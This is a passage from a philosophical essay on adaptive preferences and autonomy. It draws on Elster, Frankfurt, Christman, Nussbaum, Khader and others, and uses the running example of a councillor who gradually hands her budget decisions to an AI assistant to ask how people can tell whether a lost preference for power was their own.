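Now suppose she loses d points of power every year. Each year the loss widens the gap by d, while adaptation narrows it by a share k of its previous size. The gap stops growing when these two amounts are equal, at g = −d/k. With k = 0.5 and d = 2, it settles at −4. Her power falls from 100 to 0 in fifty years, but she never feels a loss of more than 4 points.

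If she loses all 100 points at once, she feels a loss of 100 in the first year, 50 in the second and 25 in the third.

| Year | Power left, slow loss | Felt loss, slow | Power left, sudden loss | Felt loss, sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 96 | 3 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 94 | 3.5 | 0 | 25 |
| 10 | 80 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

An annual survey of people losing power slowly would show a small dip in contentment in the first few years and then almost no change for decades. In year 10, these people would still have 80 per cent of their power, but they would report being slightly less content than people who had lost all of theirs nine years earlier.

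The slow loss causes as much dissatisfaction in total as the sudden one. In both cases the aspiration level has to fall by 100 points, and each year it falls by half of the loss felt the year before, so the felt losses must add up to 200 however quickly the power goes. But dissatisfaction peaks at a lower level in the slow loss, which matters if people act only when they are upset enough. Someone who protests whenever she feels a loss of more than 10 points would protest for four years after the sudden loss, but would never protest during the slow one.

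The result depends heavily on how fast people adapt. If they close only a twentieth of the gap each year instead of half, the felt loss keeps growing and reaches about 37 points by year 50. The Germans who became poor hardly adapted. If people respond to lost power the same way, the model is wrong about them.

The model also assumes that standards can fall without limit. Suppose instead that nobody's aspiration level can drop below 40, perhaps because people remember what they once had or see others who still have it. The slow loss then stays hidden for 32 years, until her power has fallen to 36. After that she feels every further point, and by year 50 she feels a loss of 40. With such a floor, people would eventually notice the loss, though possibly too late to do much about it.

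The model also assumes that people adapt to slow and sudden losses at the same rate. Laurin's experiments give some reason to doubt this, because people resisted restrictions that still seemed avoidable. A gradual loss may seem avoidable for a long time, so people might go on wanting what they are losing. On the other hand, the model assumes that people always know how much power they have. If they don't notice it shrinking, they might not feel any loss even if their standards never changed.

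Zhou's results fit the model in one respect. If conditions improve every year and standards lag behind, people should stay pleased while the improvement lasts, and their standards should look low compared with what they have. He found roughly this where economies had grown fast. But he studied the standards people use to judge a government while incomes are rising, so his evidence doesn't show that people also lower their standards when they lose power.

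Repeated vignettes would be a more direct test. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes this method, used in quality-of-life research, in which the same people rate the same invented people twice. If the average rating changes, their standard has probably moved. If individual ratings change a lot but the average doesn't, the method is too unreliable to show anything. Researchers could try this with residents whose council was gradually taking decisions away from them. If the residents' standards were falling, they would credit Jane with more say each time they were asked. If their ratings of Jane stayed the same while they reported having less say themselves, that would count strongly against the model.

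Another good test would compare people who had lost the same amount of influence at different speeds. The model predicts that those who lost it slowly would never be very upset. If they were at some point as upset as those who lost it overnight, speed would matter much less than the model implies.

### Measuring power without asking who is satisfied

Researchers could also measure power directly, for example by listing a person's options before and after a change. By this measure, the tenant left with only flat C has lost two options, however satisfied she is.

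But counting options can mislead too. If the landlord withdrew A and B and offered five more flats identical to C, her options would grow from three to six, though she would have lost the two flats she liked best. Somebody has to decide which options, and which differences between them, matter. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities is one attempt, but choosing what goes on such a list requires a judgment about what is good for people, which measuring satisfaction was supposed to avoid. It is also hard to tell from outside whether an option is real. A tenant may have a legal right to complain about the heating but know that the last person who complained had to move out.

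Researchers could instead count how often people refuse what others propose for them, but a low count can mean either that people have little power or that they have a lot. Suppose the tenants in a building can veto rent increases and haven't done so in ten years. They may be afraid of the landlord or not know about the veto. Or the landlord, knowing about the veto, may never have proposed an increase they would reject. In that case the veto gives them a great deal of power without being used. A count of how often people overrule an AI system is ambiguous in the same way.

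Researchers would learn more by finding out what happened to the tenants who did refuse something, and whether the landlord's demands changed when the veto was introduced. If rents rose at least as fast afterwards, the veto probably gave tenants little power. This comparison requires records from before the change or a similar building without a veto, and often neither exists.

Power should also be visible in whether outcomes change when people's wishes change. Agreement between the two is not enough, because people may have come to want what they were going to get anyway. If a drought makes residents want a reservoir and the council then builds one, the residents may have influenced the decision, or the council may have been responding to the drought itself. The evidence would be better if the residents had changed their minds for a reason that gave the council no motive of its own to act.

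The last possibility is to restore a lost option and watch what people do. If most of the tenants in flat C move as soon as A is available again, their contentment with C was a poor guide to what they wanted. This tests behaviour instead of survey answers, but it is often impossible. Some losses are permanent, and others may be reversible only by the person who took the option away.

A tenant who stays is also harder to interpret. She may doubt that the landlord will keep his word, or no longer have the money to move. Her friends may all live near C by now. Researchers could rule out these explanations one at a time, by offering her a secure lease and paying for the move. If she still prefers C, they will know that she has a choice and what she wants, but not whether she would have wanted C if A had been available all along.

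## Can the way a preference was formed show whether it is one's own?

A tenant who stays in flat C after every obstacle to leaving has gone clearly wants to live there. Many philosophers judge whether that preference is her own by looking at how she came to have it, or at how she regards it now. These approaches are called procedural because they leave aside what the preference is for, so a preference for a secluded life can pass as easily as one for an independent life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that part of their appeal is that nobody has to decide how another person should live.

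Philosophers usually discuss this as a question about autonomy, which means governing oneself by desires and values that are one's own. The town councillor is a useful test case because she stopped wanting to choose the budget while the assistant was taking over that choice. Is her preference for leaving it to the assistant her own?

### Elster's missing definition

Elster thinks autonomy does for desires what good judgment does for beliefs. A rational belief is based on the available evidence, but as Colburn points out, Elster never finds an equivalent standard for desires. He considers counting as autonomous only the desires that a person has deliberately chosen, acquired or modified, but rejects the idea. Instead, he treats autonomy as a "mere residual". He lists a few irrational ways of forming desires, including sour grapes, and counts all other desires as autonomous.

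Colburn objects that this is circular. Growing used to an assistant isn't on Elster's list. To decide whether it belongs there, we would have to know whether it undermines the councillor's autonomy, which is what we wanted the list to tell us. Elster could instead start from cases everyone agrees are bad and look for what they have in common. Colburn allows that this might work, but only if we can say why those cases are bad before we know what autonomy is.

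Elster's account might still be defensible if he could explain how adaptation differs from character planning, which he considers harmless. Colburn finds three suggestions in Elster's work and rejects them all.

In one passage Elster calls adaptation a "purely causal process" and contrasts it with the planner's conscious strategy. But planning has causes too. A Stoic may train himself not to want wealth because he read a certain book or lost a fortune, and if the training works, it works through ordinary psychological causes.

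Elsewhere Elster stresses that people adapt their preferences without intending or noticing it. As a test of whether a preference is one's own, this rules out far too many, as the example of hunger showed. It would also rule out the councillor's loss of interest in budgets, whatever the reason for it, simply because she didn't intend it.

Elster also suggests that drives shape adaptive preferences, while meta-preferences shape planned ones. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. Colburn's counterexample is a woman who is always very hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can get as much as possible. Her hunger is a drive, yet she is plainly planning her character. A deeper problem is that Elster assumes a person's meta-preferences are her own.

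Elster mentions other differences, which Colburn reads as descriptions rather than definitions. Adaptation tends to go further than it needs to, and it usually works by belittling what the person can't have, while a planner is more likely to find new merit in what she can have. These differences could still serve as evidence. If the councillor has started to sneer at colleagues who write their own budgets, her preference looks more like sour grapes than if she only enjoys her free evenings.

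### Approving of one's own desires

People can examine what is going on in their minds and approve or disapprove of it. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) thinks this ability is probably unique to human beings. In the 1970s, he and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin began to base theories of autonomy on it.

Frankfurt's best-known examples are drug addicts. One craves the drug but wishes the craving did not move him to act, so when he takes the drug, he lacks the will he wants to have. Another is content with his craving. According to Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory*, if this willing addict stopped wanting the drug, he would do whatever was necessary to want it again. Both men may crave the drug equally, but only the willing addict endorses his craving. Philosophers call the craving a first-order desire, and they call the wish that it should or should not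 lead to action a second-order desire.

Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also holds that people are autonomous only when they identify with what motivates them, but he adds conditions on how they come to identify with it. He wanted these conditions to exclude influences such as hypnosis and subliminal messages. As Colburn notes, Dworkin admitted that he could not give a general account of what such influences have in common.

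By Frankfurt's test, the councillor's indifference to the budget is her own if she wholeheartedly approves of being someone who leaves it to the assistant, but not if she wishes she still cared enough to fight. It doesn't matter what made her indifferent. This is an advantage of the test, since all desires have causes outside the person.

Frankfurt wrote in 1971, in a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, that a person may feel unfree even though her will matches her second-order wishes, if she realizes that the match is "only a happy chance". The councillor would be in this position if she approved of her indifference but saw that she had done nothing to bring it about. The case is similar to that of the tenant whose landlord happened to assign her the flat she liked best.

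Marilyn Friedman published a counterexample to such theories in 1986. She imagines a woman whose upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband. The woman doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be a wife without such disobedient desires. On Dworkin's theory, it seems, she would be governing herself if she overrode her reluctance. Friedman thinks the reluctance may be more her own than the wish to be obedient. Colburn agrees, and adds that this wish could itself be an adaptive preference if her society offers little to independent women. Yet if the wish reshaped her other desires, the result would be character planning by Elster's definition, because a meta-preference rather than a drive would have caused the change.

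If she did lose her reluctance, she would resemble the Deferential Wife, an example that the philosopher Thomas Hill invented and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. This woman buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. When she forms interests of her own, she counts them as less important than his. She seems to have no mixed feelings about this, so by Frankfurt's test she is more autonomous than the woman who still resents the dishes.

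One repair is to ask whether she wants to have the wish to be obedient, but the same question then arises about her answer, and so on without end. Frankfurt at first replied that a person can stop the series by committing herself decisively. The philosopher Gary Watson called this arbitrary, and according to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later agreed that his notion of a decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure".

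His improved answer, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, is that a person may stop deliberating when she has no reservations and sees no reason to continue. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) gives a later version, in which she must be satisfied with her higher-order desire, meaning that she has no aversion to it at a still higher level. This seems reasonable, since someone who has checked a sum and found no mistake doesn't have to keep checking it. But the Deferential Wife has no reservations either, and a hypnotist could remove anyone's.

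Friedman's solution was to deny that higher-order desires have special authority. She asked instead whether a person's desires and values fit together at every level, so the obedient wish no longer automatically takes priority. John Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, objects that a brainwasher could produce desires that fit together perfectly. Looking at a longer stretch of time doesn't help, he adds, because severe conditioning could make a whole life coherent.

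In her later work, Friedman accepts that a woman who stays with an abusive husband may be autonomous if she stays because of religious norms she really cares about. She warns that people's reflections under such conditions are less likely to reveal what they care about. She also ranks this woman as less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. That ranking seems to depend partly on what the norms are, not only on how the woman reflects on them.

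### Would she have objected?

Christman instead asks about the history of a preference. Mele (1993) quotes his three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person must not have resisted the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Second, her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Christman's standard of rationality is low. It requires only that the person's beliefs not obviously contradict one another and that, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.

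Suppose someone had kept the councillor informed about what was happening to her. She might well have accepted each change as it came. Having the assistant draft proposals saved time, the ranking was helpful, and by the third year she had little to add to the ranking. But if someone had described all three years to her at the start, she might have refused. Christman's conditions refer to the process by which a desire develops, but they don't settle whether she should judge that process step by step or as a whole. When the changes are gradual, whether her preference counts as her own may depend on which she does.

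In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, a reply to Mele, Christman (1993) admits other difficulties. He concedes that what someone would have done can depend on irrelevant accidents. The councillor might have objected only because she heard about the plan on a bad morning. He also concedes that a person might love being able to play the piano but hate the way she was taught. She would have resisted the lessons if she could, yet it would be odd to conclude that her love of playing isn't hers.

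He later revised the test, and Quante (2012) quotes and criticizes the revision in *Autonomous by default*. The test is now whether a person who reflected at length on how she acquired a value would be alienated from it, meaning she would feel and judge that it had no place in an acceptable story of her life. Her reflection must also be free of distorting factors. The pianist passes, because she can hate the lessons and still accept the playing. But the revised test relies on the councillor's response now, after three years of adjustment, whereas the original was about the councillor as she was while the assistant was taking over.

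Quante finds the word "alienated" ambiguous. If it covers only violent rejection, the test is too easy, since a councillor who feels uneasy about the assistant and jokes about it would pass. If it covers every reservation, hardly anyone's values would be their own. He prefers to presume that people are autonomous until somebody has a specific reason to doubt it. The councillor's critics would then have to point to something that went wrong, beyond the fact that she changed her mind.

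The philosopher Paul Benson raised a harder case in 1991. An eighteen-year-old student does well in her studies and has many friends, but she feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", so she spends a great deal of time and money on her hair, cosmetics and figure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Benson doubts that she would have resisted these standards of beauty even if she had known how she was acquiring them, because they are so deeply ingrained. She therefore seems to pass Christman's test, although many people would say that the fashion industry's values aren't really hers.

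Christman can reply that the student's sense of worth is one of the factors that distort reflection. But to know this, we need a way to tell influences that distort reflection from those that make it possible. An influence doesn't count as distorting just because the student would think differently without it, since a person who loves poetry would also think differently if nobody had taught her to read. Elster had no way to decide what belonged on his list of bad mechanisms, and Christman needs a similar list of distorting factors.

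### The brainwashed philosopher

Alfred Mele's manipulation cases take outside influence on a person's values to an extreme. In one, Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher. Her colleague Beth is just as able but cares about other things and works less. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Afterward, Beth reflects on her new devotion to philosophy and embraces it as sincerely as Ann embraces hers.

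If only a person's present state of mind matters, Ann and Beth are equally autonomous. Most people think they aren't. Under Christman's original test, Beth is not autonomous, because the old Beth would have resisted if she had known what was happening. The revised test has more trouble reaching this result, because it depends on how the new Beth responds. When she learns what the dean did, she may be grateful to him, since someone with her present values would rather be a productive philosopher than an idle one. She fails the revised test only if the values the brainwashers gave her count as distorting her reflection.

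Mele and several other philosophers think instead that a person lacks the necessary kind of history if her values took hold in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her own mental life. This clearly happened to Beth. The councillor's change of heart probably didn't come about this way, since she read the rankings, argued about some of them and could have ignored them all. But she argued less each year, and a capacity can weaken from lack of use without being bypassed.

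People who judge only by present states of mind could insist that Beth's new values are hers. *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism* (2021) questions what role intuitions should have in Mele's thought experiments. Sripada explains in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* that philosophers disagree about why manipulated people seem unfree. Some say that they lack ultimate control over their actions, others that the manipulation has damaged their psychological capacities. Beth's capacities may be intact, and if so, damage wouldn't explain why she seems unfree. A lack of ultimate control might, but Ann lacks it too, because she didn't choose whatever made her so hard-working.

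### Influences that have to stay hidden

No one manipulates Aesop's fox into deciding that the grapes he can't reach are sour, so an account of adaptive preferences can't require a manipulator. Colburn looks for something that the fox and the victims of manipulation have in common.

He takes autonomy to mean deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. This doesn't require much conscious reflection. His example is a talented geneticist and pianist who spends her life looking for a cure for cancer. She may never have weighed science against music, but she knew she had the choice and could have explained it if someone had asked.

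Colburn thinks covert influence is what undermines autonomy. An influence is covert if it explains a person's preference only as long as she is unaware of it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema inserts single frames advertising ice cream into a film. The audience didn't want ice cream when they came in, but during the interval they do. If someone asks them why, they will say how good ice cream is. They can't sincerely give that as their reason and also believe that they want it only because of the hidden frames.

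The fox is in the same position. Once he sees that he calls the grapes sour only because he can't reach them, that can no longer be his reason for believing they are sour. A character planner, by contrast, can say openly that she is learning to do without grapes because they are out of reach. Hunger isn't covert either, since people who learn what causes it go on being hungry for the same reason. So Colburn can separate adaptation from planning without condemning every desire that arises unconsciously.

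His verdict on the councillor depends on what she believes. Suppose she thinks the assistant's budgets are better than hers, but thinks so only because she can no longer get her own adopted. She couldn't keep that belief if she understood where it came from, so the influence is covert. Now suppose she has simply stopped caring because she no longer has a real part in the decision. She could realize this and still not care, so the influence isn't covert and she passes his test.

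This looks like a gap in the test, because many people know exactly why they gave something up. Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker in Nussbaum's book, saw no point in getting upset over things that would not change. She could accurately explain why she accepted her situation, but that does little to show that she wanted to be treated as she was at the kiln. Colburn could reply that he claims only that a covertly influenced preference isn't independent, and leaves open whether all other preferences are independent. He could also say that resignation isn't what Elster meant by adaptation. In either case, someone can lose power and accept the loss without any covert influence.

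### Does it help to tell her?

Crisp and Colburn accept that people may still want ice cream after they learn about the hidden frames. But Colburn thinks the explanation of their desire must then change. Either they find their own reasons for eating ice cream, or they reject the desire and experience it as an unwanted craving.

Disclosure works best when the influence depends on a silly association, which stops working once it is stated. Crisp's example is Pongo Peach, a fictional cosmetics brand whose advertisements appeal to customers' unconscious desire for adventure. He asks whether anyone would buy it if the advertisements openly said that people with a sense of adventure should use it.

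People who want ice cream, however, can easily give a good reason for wanting it, since it tastes nice. After learning about the hidden frames, they may sincerely adopt this reason, although they would never have gone to the kiosk for that reason alone. Someone could test this with three audiences. One would see the ordinary film, another the film with the hidden frames, and a third the film with the hidden frames followed by a notice explaining them. If disclosure restored people's own judgment, those who had read the notice should buy no more ice cream than those who had seen the ordinary film.

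The councillor can also give a good reason for her preference, because the assistant's budgets may well be sound. A warning that its rankings can influence her priorities would probably change little. It would be more useful to tell her that the assistant had ranked a proposal for her part of town fortieth, so she never saw it, and that she had fought for a similar proposal three years ago. She could then judge whether she had changed her mind about that kind of spending or had just stopped seeing proposals for it.

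Even telling Beth the whole story in detail would not be enough, because she might still thank the dean. Christman makes this point against the philosopher Robert Young's proposal that a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. He argues that strong enough conditioning will also make the person identify with the desire.

Secrecy doesn't always threaten autonomy. A smoker who can't get rid of his craving through willpower might hire a hypnotist and ask not to know how the treatment works. Colburn counts a case like this as character planning, because the decision to undergo the treatment isn't covert even if the methods are. Christman goes further, saying that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, he can imagine someone who would autonomously choose to have her preferences formed that way. So it may matter more whether a person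 agreed to the influence beforehand than whether she hears about it afterwards. The councillor agreed to use an assistant that drafted proposals, but she never asked it to make her care less about budgets.

### When the same influence shapes the reflection

Beth's gratitude and the Deferential Wife's contentment create the same difficulty. Frankfurt relies on whether a person approves of her desires, Christman on how she would respond to their history, and Colburn on what she would judge valuable if she reflected. Whatever shaped her preferences may have shaped those responses too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) reports this as a standard objection to theories that require people to approve of their own desires. Manipulation or oppression may affect a person's judgments about herself as much as her everyday choices. Those judgments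 may also be rationalizations, even when nobody has manipulated her.

Suppose the councillor has learned from working with the assistant to judge a budget mainly by whether it passes on time. When she asks herself whether she was right to leave the budget to the assistant, she applies this standard and concludes that she was. Her reflection may be careful and sincere, but it doesn't independently confirm that she was right. Developers face the same problem if they hope AI systems will influence people only in ways those people would endorse on reflection.

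But if outside influence were enough to discredit a person's ability to reflect, nobody's preferences would be authentic, because parents and schools shape that ability in everyone. Dworkin therefore wanted to distinguish influences that subvert people's critical faculties from those that improve them, which is much harder than detecting influence.

It also matters how much of a person's judgment has changed. The brainwashers could have altered anything in Beth's mind that affects how she sees her work. Three years with an assistant have affected the councillor's views about budgets, but probably did not change her memory of earlier fights, her sense of fairness or her opinion of other people's conduct. She can use these to check the rest of her judgment. For example, she could read about a councillor in another town who has handed over the same decisions to an assistant. If she thinks the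 other councillor is neglecting her job, her approval of her own arrangement looks like self-deception. If she approves of both, she may be right about both, or her standard for all councillors may have shifted.

She could also rank the proposals herself for a few months before looking at the assistant's list. This does more than disclosing the assistant's influence, because it removes that influence for a while. If her rankings came to differ from the assistant's and she wanted to defend them, that would suggest that her indifference depended on having the list. The result would be hard to interpret if she had lost the ability to judge budgets, since she might keep agreeing with the assistant for lack of a better idea.

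Other people can help with reflection without telling anyone what to conclude. The philosopher Diana Meyers thinks of autonomy as a set of skills, such as introspection and imagination, which oppression can damage and education can strengthen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes education programmes for women in communities that practise genital cutting. One programme encouraged them to explore their feelings about their sexuality. Another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but not their culture. A woman who goes through such a programme and still supports the practice gives better evidence of what she values than one who has never thought about the alternative. Sceptics can object that the organizers are shaping her too, by deciding what she should imagine.

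These methods work only if some part of the person's judgment has escaped the influence. That is plausible for someone who changed as an adult over three years, but much less certain for a woman who learned deference as a small child from everyone she knew and has no earlier standards to recall. She may approve of her deference, accept its history and explain accurately why she defers. *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) describes a deep disagreement between philosophers who would accept her preference on such grounds and those who also require that she be able to recognize and respond to the norms that apply to her choices. Others think the problem is what she prefers, or how little else she could have chosen.

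## Can the content of a preference, or the options behind it, show that something is wrong?

Nussbaum thinks what a person has given up matters, because the same process can lead people to give up a childish dream or a basic right.

Nussbaum makes this point against Elster with ordinary examples. Children want to fly like birds and later stop wanting to. She once hoped to become the best opera singer in the world, and many short people have hoped to be basketball stars. Like the fox, these people stopped wanting what they couldn't have, but they are probably better off for it.

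Elster worried more about people like the subjects of feudal lords, who did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum agrees that something had gone wrong in their case, but she doesn't think Elster can explain how they differ from the disappointed opera singer. She says they had stopped wanting something they had a right to. This explanation requires a theory of what people have a right to.

### Nussbaum's list

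Nussbaum's theory is a list of ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; the use of the senses, imagination and thought; emotional attachment; practical reason; affiliation with others; a relationship with the natural world; play; and control over one's environment. Control includes being able to take an effective part in the political choices that govern one's life. Nussbaum wants governments to guarantee everyone at least a minimum of each.

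Nussbaum's list affects which preferences count. If two women have never examined their views about schooling, a procedural test would treat them alike, even if one grew up taking it for granted that girls go to school and the other that they don't. Nussbaum would count the first woman's preference as a reason to guarantee girls an education, but would not count the second woman's as a reason against it.

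Nussbaum thinks we already make such judgments without noticing. The Self-Employed Women's Association, an Indian organization, showed poor women videos of others like them doing new things, such as working in health care. Lila Datania, a vegetable seller who made some of the videos, said the videos gave viewers the confidence to try new things. But videos can also teach women that they deserve abuse. Nussbaum doubts that anyone could explain why only the first kind of change is progress without assuming that self-respect and economic independence are good.

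Nussbaum's list of central capabilities guarantees opportunities, which people may decline to use. A monk who gives up sex is not rejecting a central capability if he could have chosen otherwise. So her test applies mainly to public policy. A government shouldn't deny a woman the vote because she says she has no use for it, but it shouldn't force her to vote either.

Nussbaum defends starting from a list partly by pointing out that laws and institutions shape what people want. She takes this argument from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who cites studies in which people valued an object more when they owned it than when they could buy it. If a law can create the preferences that seem to support it, those preferences can't justify the law.

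She also argues that some deprivations matter whether or not anyone minds them. Having too little food would still be a deprivation even if a government could make people content with it.

These arguments show that we need some standard other than existing preferences, but not what should be on the list. Nussbaum bases the list mainly on an independent argument about what a life worthy of human dignity requires, and uses people's desires as secondary support. Desires help her find candidates for the list, and it counts in favour of a capability if people who gain it don't want to give it up, as with the women near Mahabubnagar. She expects the list to largely match what people would want under fair conditions.

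The philosopher Jessica Begon, in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), sees a danger of circularity. If we trust people's views about the central capabilities only when they already value those capabilities, their agreement proves nothing. Nussbaum can avoid this circularity by appealing to her independent argument, but then her case rests almost entirely on that argument, and people's agreement should not reassure anyone who rejects it.

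By this test, the councillor's case is no more worrying than the monk's, as long as she could still write a budget and get a hearing for it. If three years without practice have left her unable to do so, she has lost part of a capability, even if she is happy. Whether that loss puts her below the minimum depends on how much political control the minimum includes.

### Khader's definition

The philosopher Serene Khader also thinks we need a view of what is good for people, but she wants to work it out with the people concerned. Her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* defines an adaptive preference by three requirements. The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, which means a minimally good human life. The person formed it under conditions that don't support basic flourishing, and would probably change it under better ones.

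The disappointed opera singer doesn't meet this definition, because nobody needs to sing at La Scala to have a minimally good life. Neither does a rich man who had every advantage and ruined his health by drinking, because he formed his preference under good conditions. A hunger striker who would refuse food for her cause in any circumstances doesn't meet it either, because better conditions wouldn't change her mind.

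Autonomy is deliberately left out of the definition. Khader (2009), in *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, argues that treating adaptive preferences as non-autonomous picks out the wrong preferences and gives public institutions poor guidance. The Deferential Wife passes some tests of autonomy, while somebody who eats vegetables only out of childhood habit might fail them. An official who learns that a woman is not autonomous still doesn't know what she lacks or how to help her.

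A general verdict on a person would also hide how unevenly people adapt. Jayamma accepted unequal pay, but according to Nussbaum she strongly defended her bodily integrity.

Under Khader's method, a preference that looks inconsistent with basic flourishing is grounds for suspicion, and the next step is to ask the person about it. Suppose an aid worker visits a village where the women eat last and least, and say they prefer it that way. When she asks why, a widow might explain that her sons will support her in old age if they grow up strong. The widow wants to flourish as much as anyone does, and going hungry is the best means she has. A pension might change what she does, but a lecture on self-respect would be useless to her.

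Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, recommends assuming that people generally desire their own flourishing, partly because outsiders easily misjudge other cultures. The aid worker might learn that her own idea of flourishing was too narrow. She and the women would then work together to revise it and decide what to change in the village.

The women's answers may also show that their situations are quite different. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports Khader's general approach but argues for distinguishing the states that development workers call adaptive preferences, because the differences affect how to intervene. For example, a woman who has never heard of a clinic needs information, while one who is afraid to be seen there needs protection.

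An advantage of Khader's third condition is that evidence can count against the diagnosis. If the widow got a pension and still chose to go hungry, the aid worker should doubt that the preference was adaptive. But it also excludes people so thoroughly shaped by deprivation that no improvement would change their minds, and theirs may be the most complete adaptations. Elster's account seems to have the same problem, because he expected adaptive preferences to be reversible, like those of a person who prefers the city while living there and the country after moving out.

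The councillor doesn't meet the definition, because she is healthy, well paid and respected. She would meet it only if a minimally good life required more say over public decisions than she now has, and if she formed her preference under conditions that didn't support such a life. Khader developed the concept with severe deprivation in mind, and a comfortable person can lose a great deal of power without coming close to such deprivation.

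### What was closed to her when she formed the preference

Begon thinks philosophers have used the term "adaptive preference" for two separate faults. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what is good for the person, usually because she formed it irrationally. It is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to.

The fox's preference is only well-being adaptive. He would be better off if he wanted the grapes and got them, but nobody owes him any. The hungry widow's preference may be only justice adaptive. Going without food may be her best choice, but that doesn't justify a government spending less on feeding widows. If a kidnap victim becomes attached to her captor and no longer wants to leave, her preference is adaptive in both ways.

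In matters of justice, Begon tests a preference by asking whether the person lacked a central capability when she formed it. A woman who enters a religious order after considering other lives may want the same few possessions as a woman who never had the chance to own anything. Begon would count only the first woman's view as evidence about whether people need the opportunity to own property. She can do so without calling the second woman irrational or mistaken about her own life.

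This avoids the circle in Nussbaum's approach, because the woman must have had the capability but is free to dislike it. It also helps answer an objection from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who argues that Nussbaum must treat disabled people who are content with their lives as having adaptive preferences, since they lack capabilities such as full use of the senses. Begon replies that a dignified life doesn't require all five senses. Deaf people can use their senses well, and they are disabled mostly by a society designed for people who hear, which may deny them suitable schools or work. So their satisfaction with being deaf is usually good evidence. She makes an exception for conditions such as chronic pain, which take away a central capability whatever society does. In those cases she would exclude a person's view that the capability is unimportant, without questioning the person's judgment.

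However, the test is lopsided because it discounts people who reject a capability they have never had, but not people who value a capability they have always had. Someone who has always run her own affairs may overestimate how bad it would be to hand some of them over.

Another difficulty is that people's expectations can fall over time. Begon thinks the list should vary with what people can reasonably expect at the time, so a sixteenth-century villager was not entitled to modern medicine. This is sensible when expectations rise. But if people gradually came to expect less control over their lives, they might write a shorter list, and preferences that now look adaptive would stop looking that way. Begon could reply that the lower expectations would be unreasonable, though to show this she would need a standard that doesn't fall with them.

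The councillor easily passes Begon's test because she fought over budgets for years before she lost interest. A colleague elected after the assistant arrived might fail it, because he may never have had a real chance to shape a budget. If so, we can learn little from his contentment about whether councillors need that chance. Even though the two could answer a questionnaire identically, only her answers would be evidence that councillors can do without this power.

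In 2016, Rosa Terlazzo published a related account of autonomy that sets a standard for the options a person has but not for the option she prefers. She therefore calls it indirectly substantive. Two sisters-in-law might both defer to their husbands, want exactly the same life, and have equally careful reasons for wanting it. But one could have trained as a nurse and lived alone, while the other had no realistic alternative to marriage. Terlazzo's approach allows us to criticize the second woman's preference without claiming that her judgment is worse or that nobody should want to defer.

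But a lack of options doesn't prove that the lack caused the preference. The second woman might have chosen the same marriage from a hundred alternatives. Khader's third condition would then exclude her, because better options wouldn't change her mind. If we judge only by options, we can't distinguish her from a woman who gave up hoping for anything else. This is a serious weakness if we want to know whether a preference is authentic, but it matters less if we want to know whether a woman has power, since both women would be stuck if they changed their minds.

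### Circumstances that defeat autonomy by themselves

Some philosophers go further and say that a person who lacks options is not autonomous, whatever her state of mind. Philosophers call these accounts relational, or socially constitutive, because they make a person's social conditions part of what autonomy is.

Marina Oshana imagines two women who decide to be submissive housewives through the same psychological process. One could leave, and the other lives in a society with no way out. Oshana thinks the second woman is less autonomous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oshana takes autonomy to require actual power over the important matters in one's life. A medieval serf may have approved of his position, but his lord still controlled his daily life. Joseph Raz gives the example of a woman on a desert island who spends every moment escaping from a wild animal. Her mind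 may work perfectly well, but she has no room to decide how to live.

Natalie Stoljar at first defended a test based on what a person prefers. In 2014 she proposed instead that people need the freedom to do otherwise than oppressive norms demand. Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, takes this to mean that a person must be able to defy such norms without loss. To apply this idea to the councillor, we should find out what she would lose if she stopped using the assistant. She is free to stop if she would lose only a few evenings to writing her own budget, but she has much less freedom than the rules suggest if colleagues would stop cooperating with her and her party would drop her.

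On Andrea Westlund's account, an autonomous person is prepared to answer for her commitments when others challenge them. Westlund describes two fundamentalist women who accept a subordinate position. One is ready to consider criticism and reply to it, even if it never convinces her, and the other isn't. Westlund counts only the first as autonomous. By this standard, the councillor should be able to tell an angry resident why the budget closes his library. She would fail if she could only repeat that the assistant had ranked the closure highly. But a confident answer doesn't always show independence. Benson's student, who spends so much on her appearance, might defend the fashion industry's standards very well because she has absorbed them so completely.

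Khader objects to relational accounts that make good social conditions part of autonomy. Feminists have conflicting intuitions about which women are autonomous, so she looks at what they want the concept to do. They want it to describe a kind of character that helps women resist oppression and to limit interference in women's lives. She thinks these accounts do neither well.

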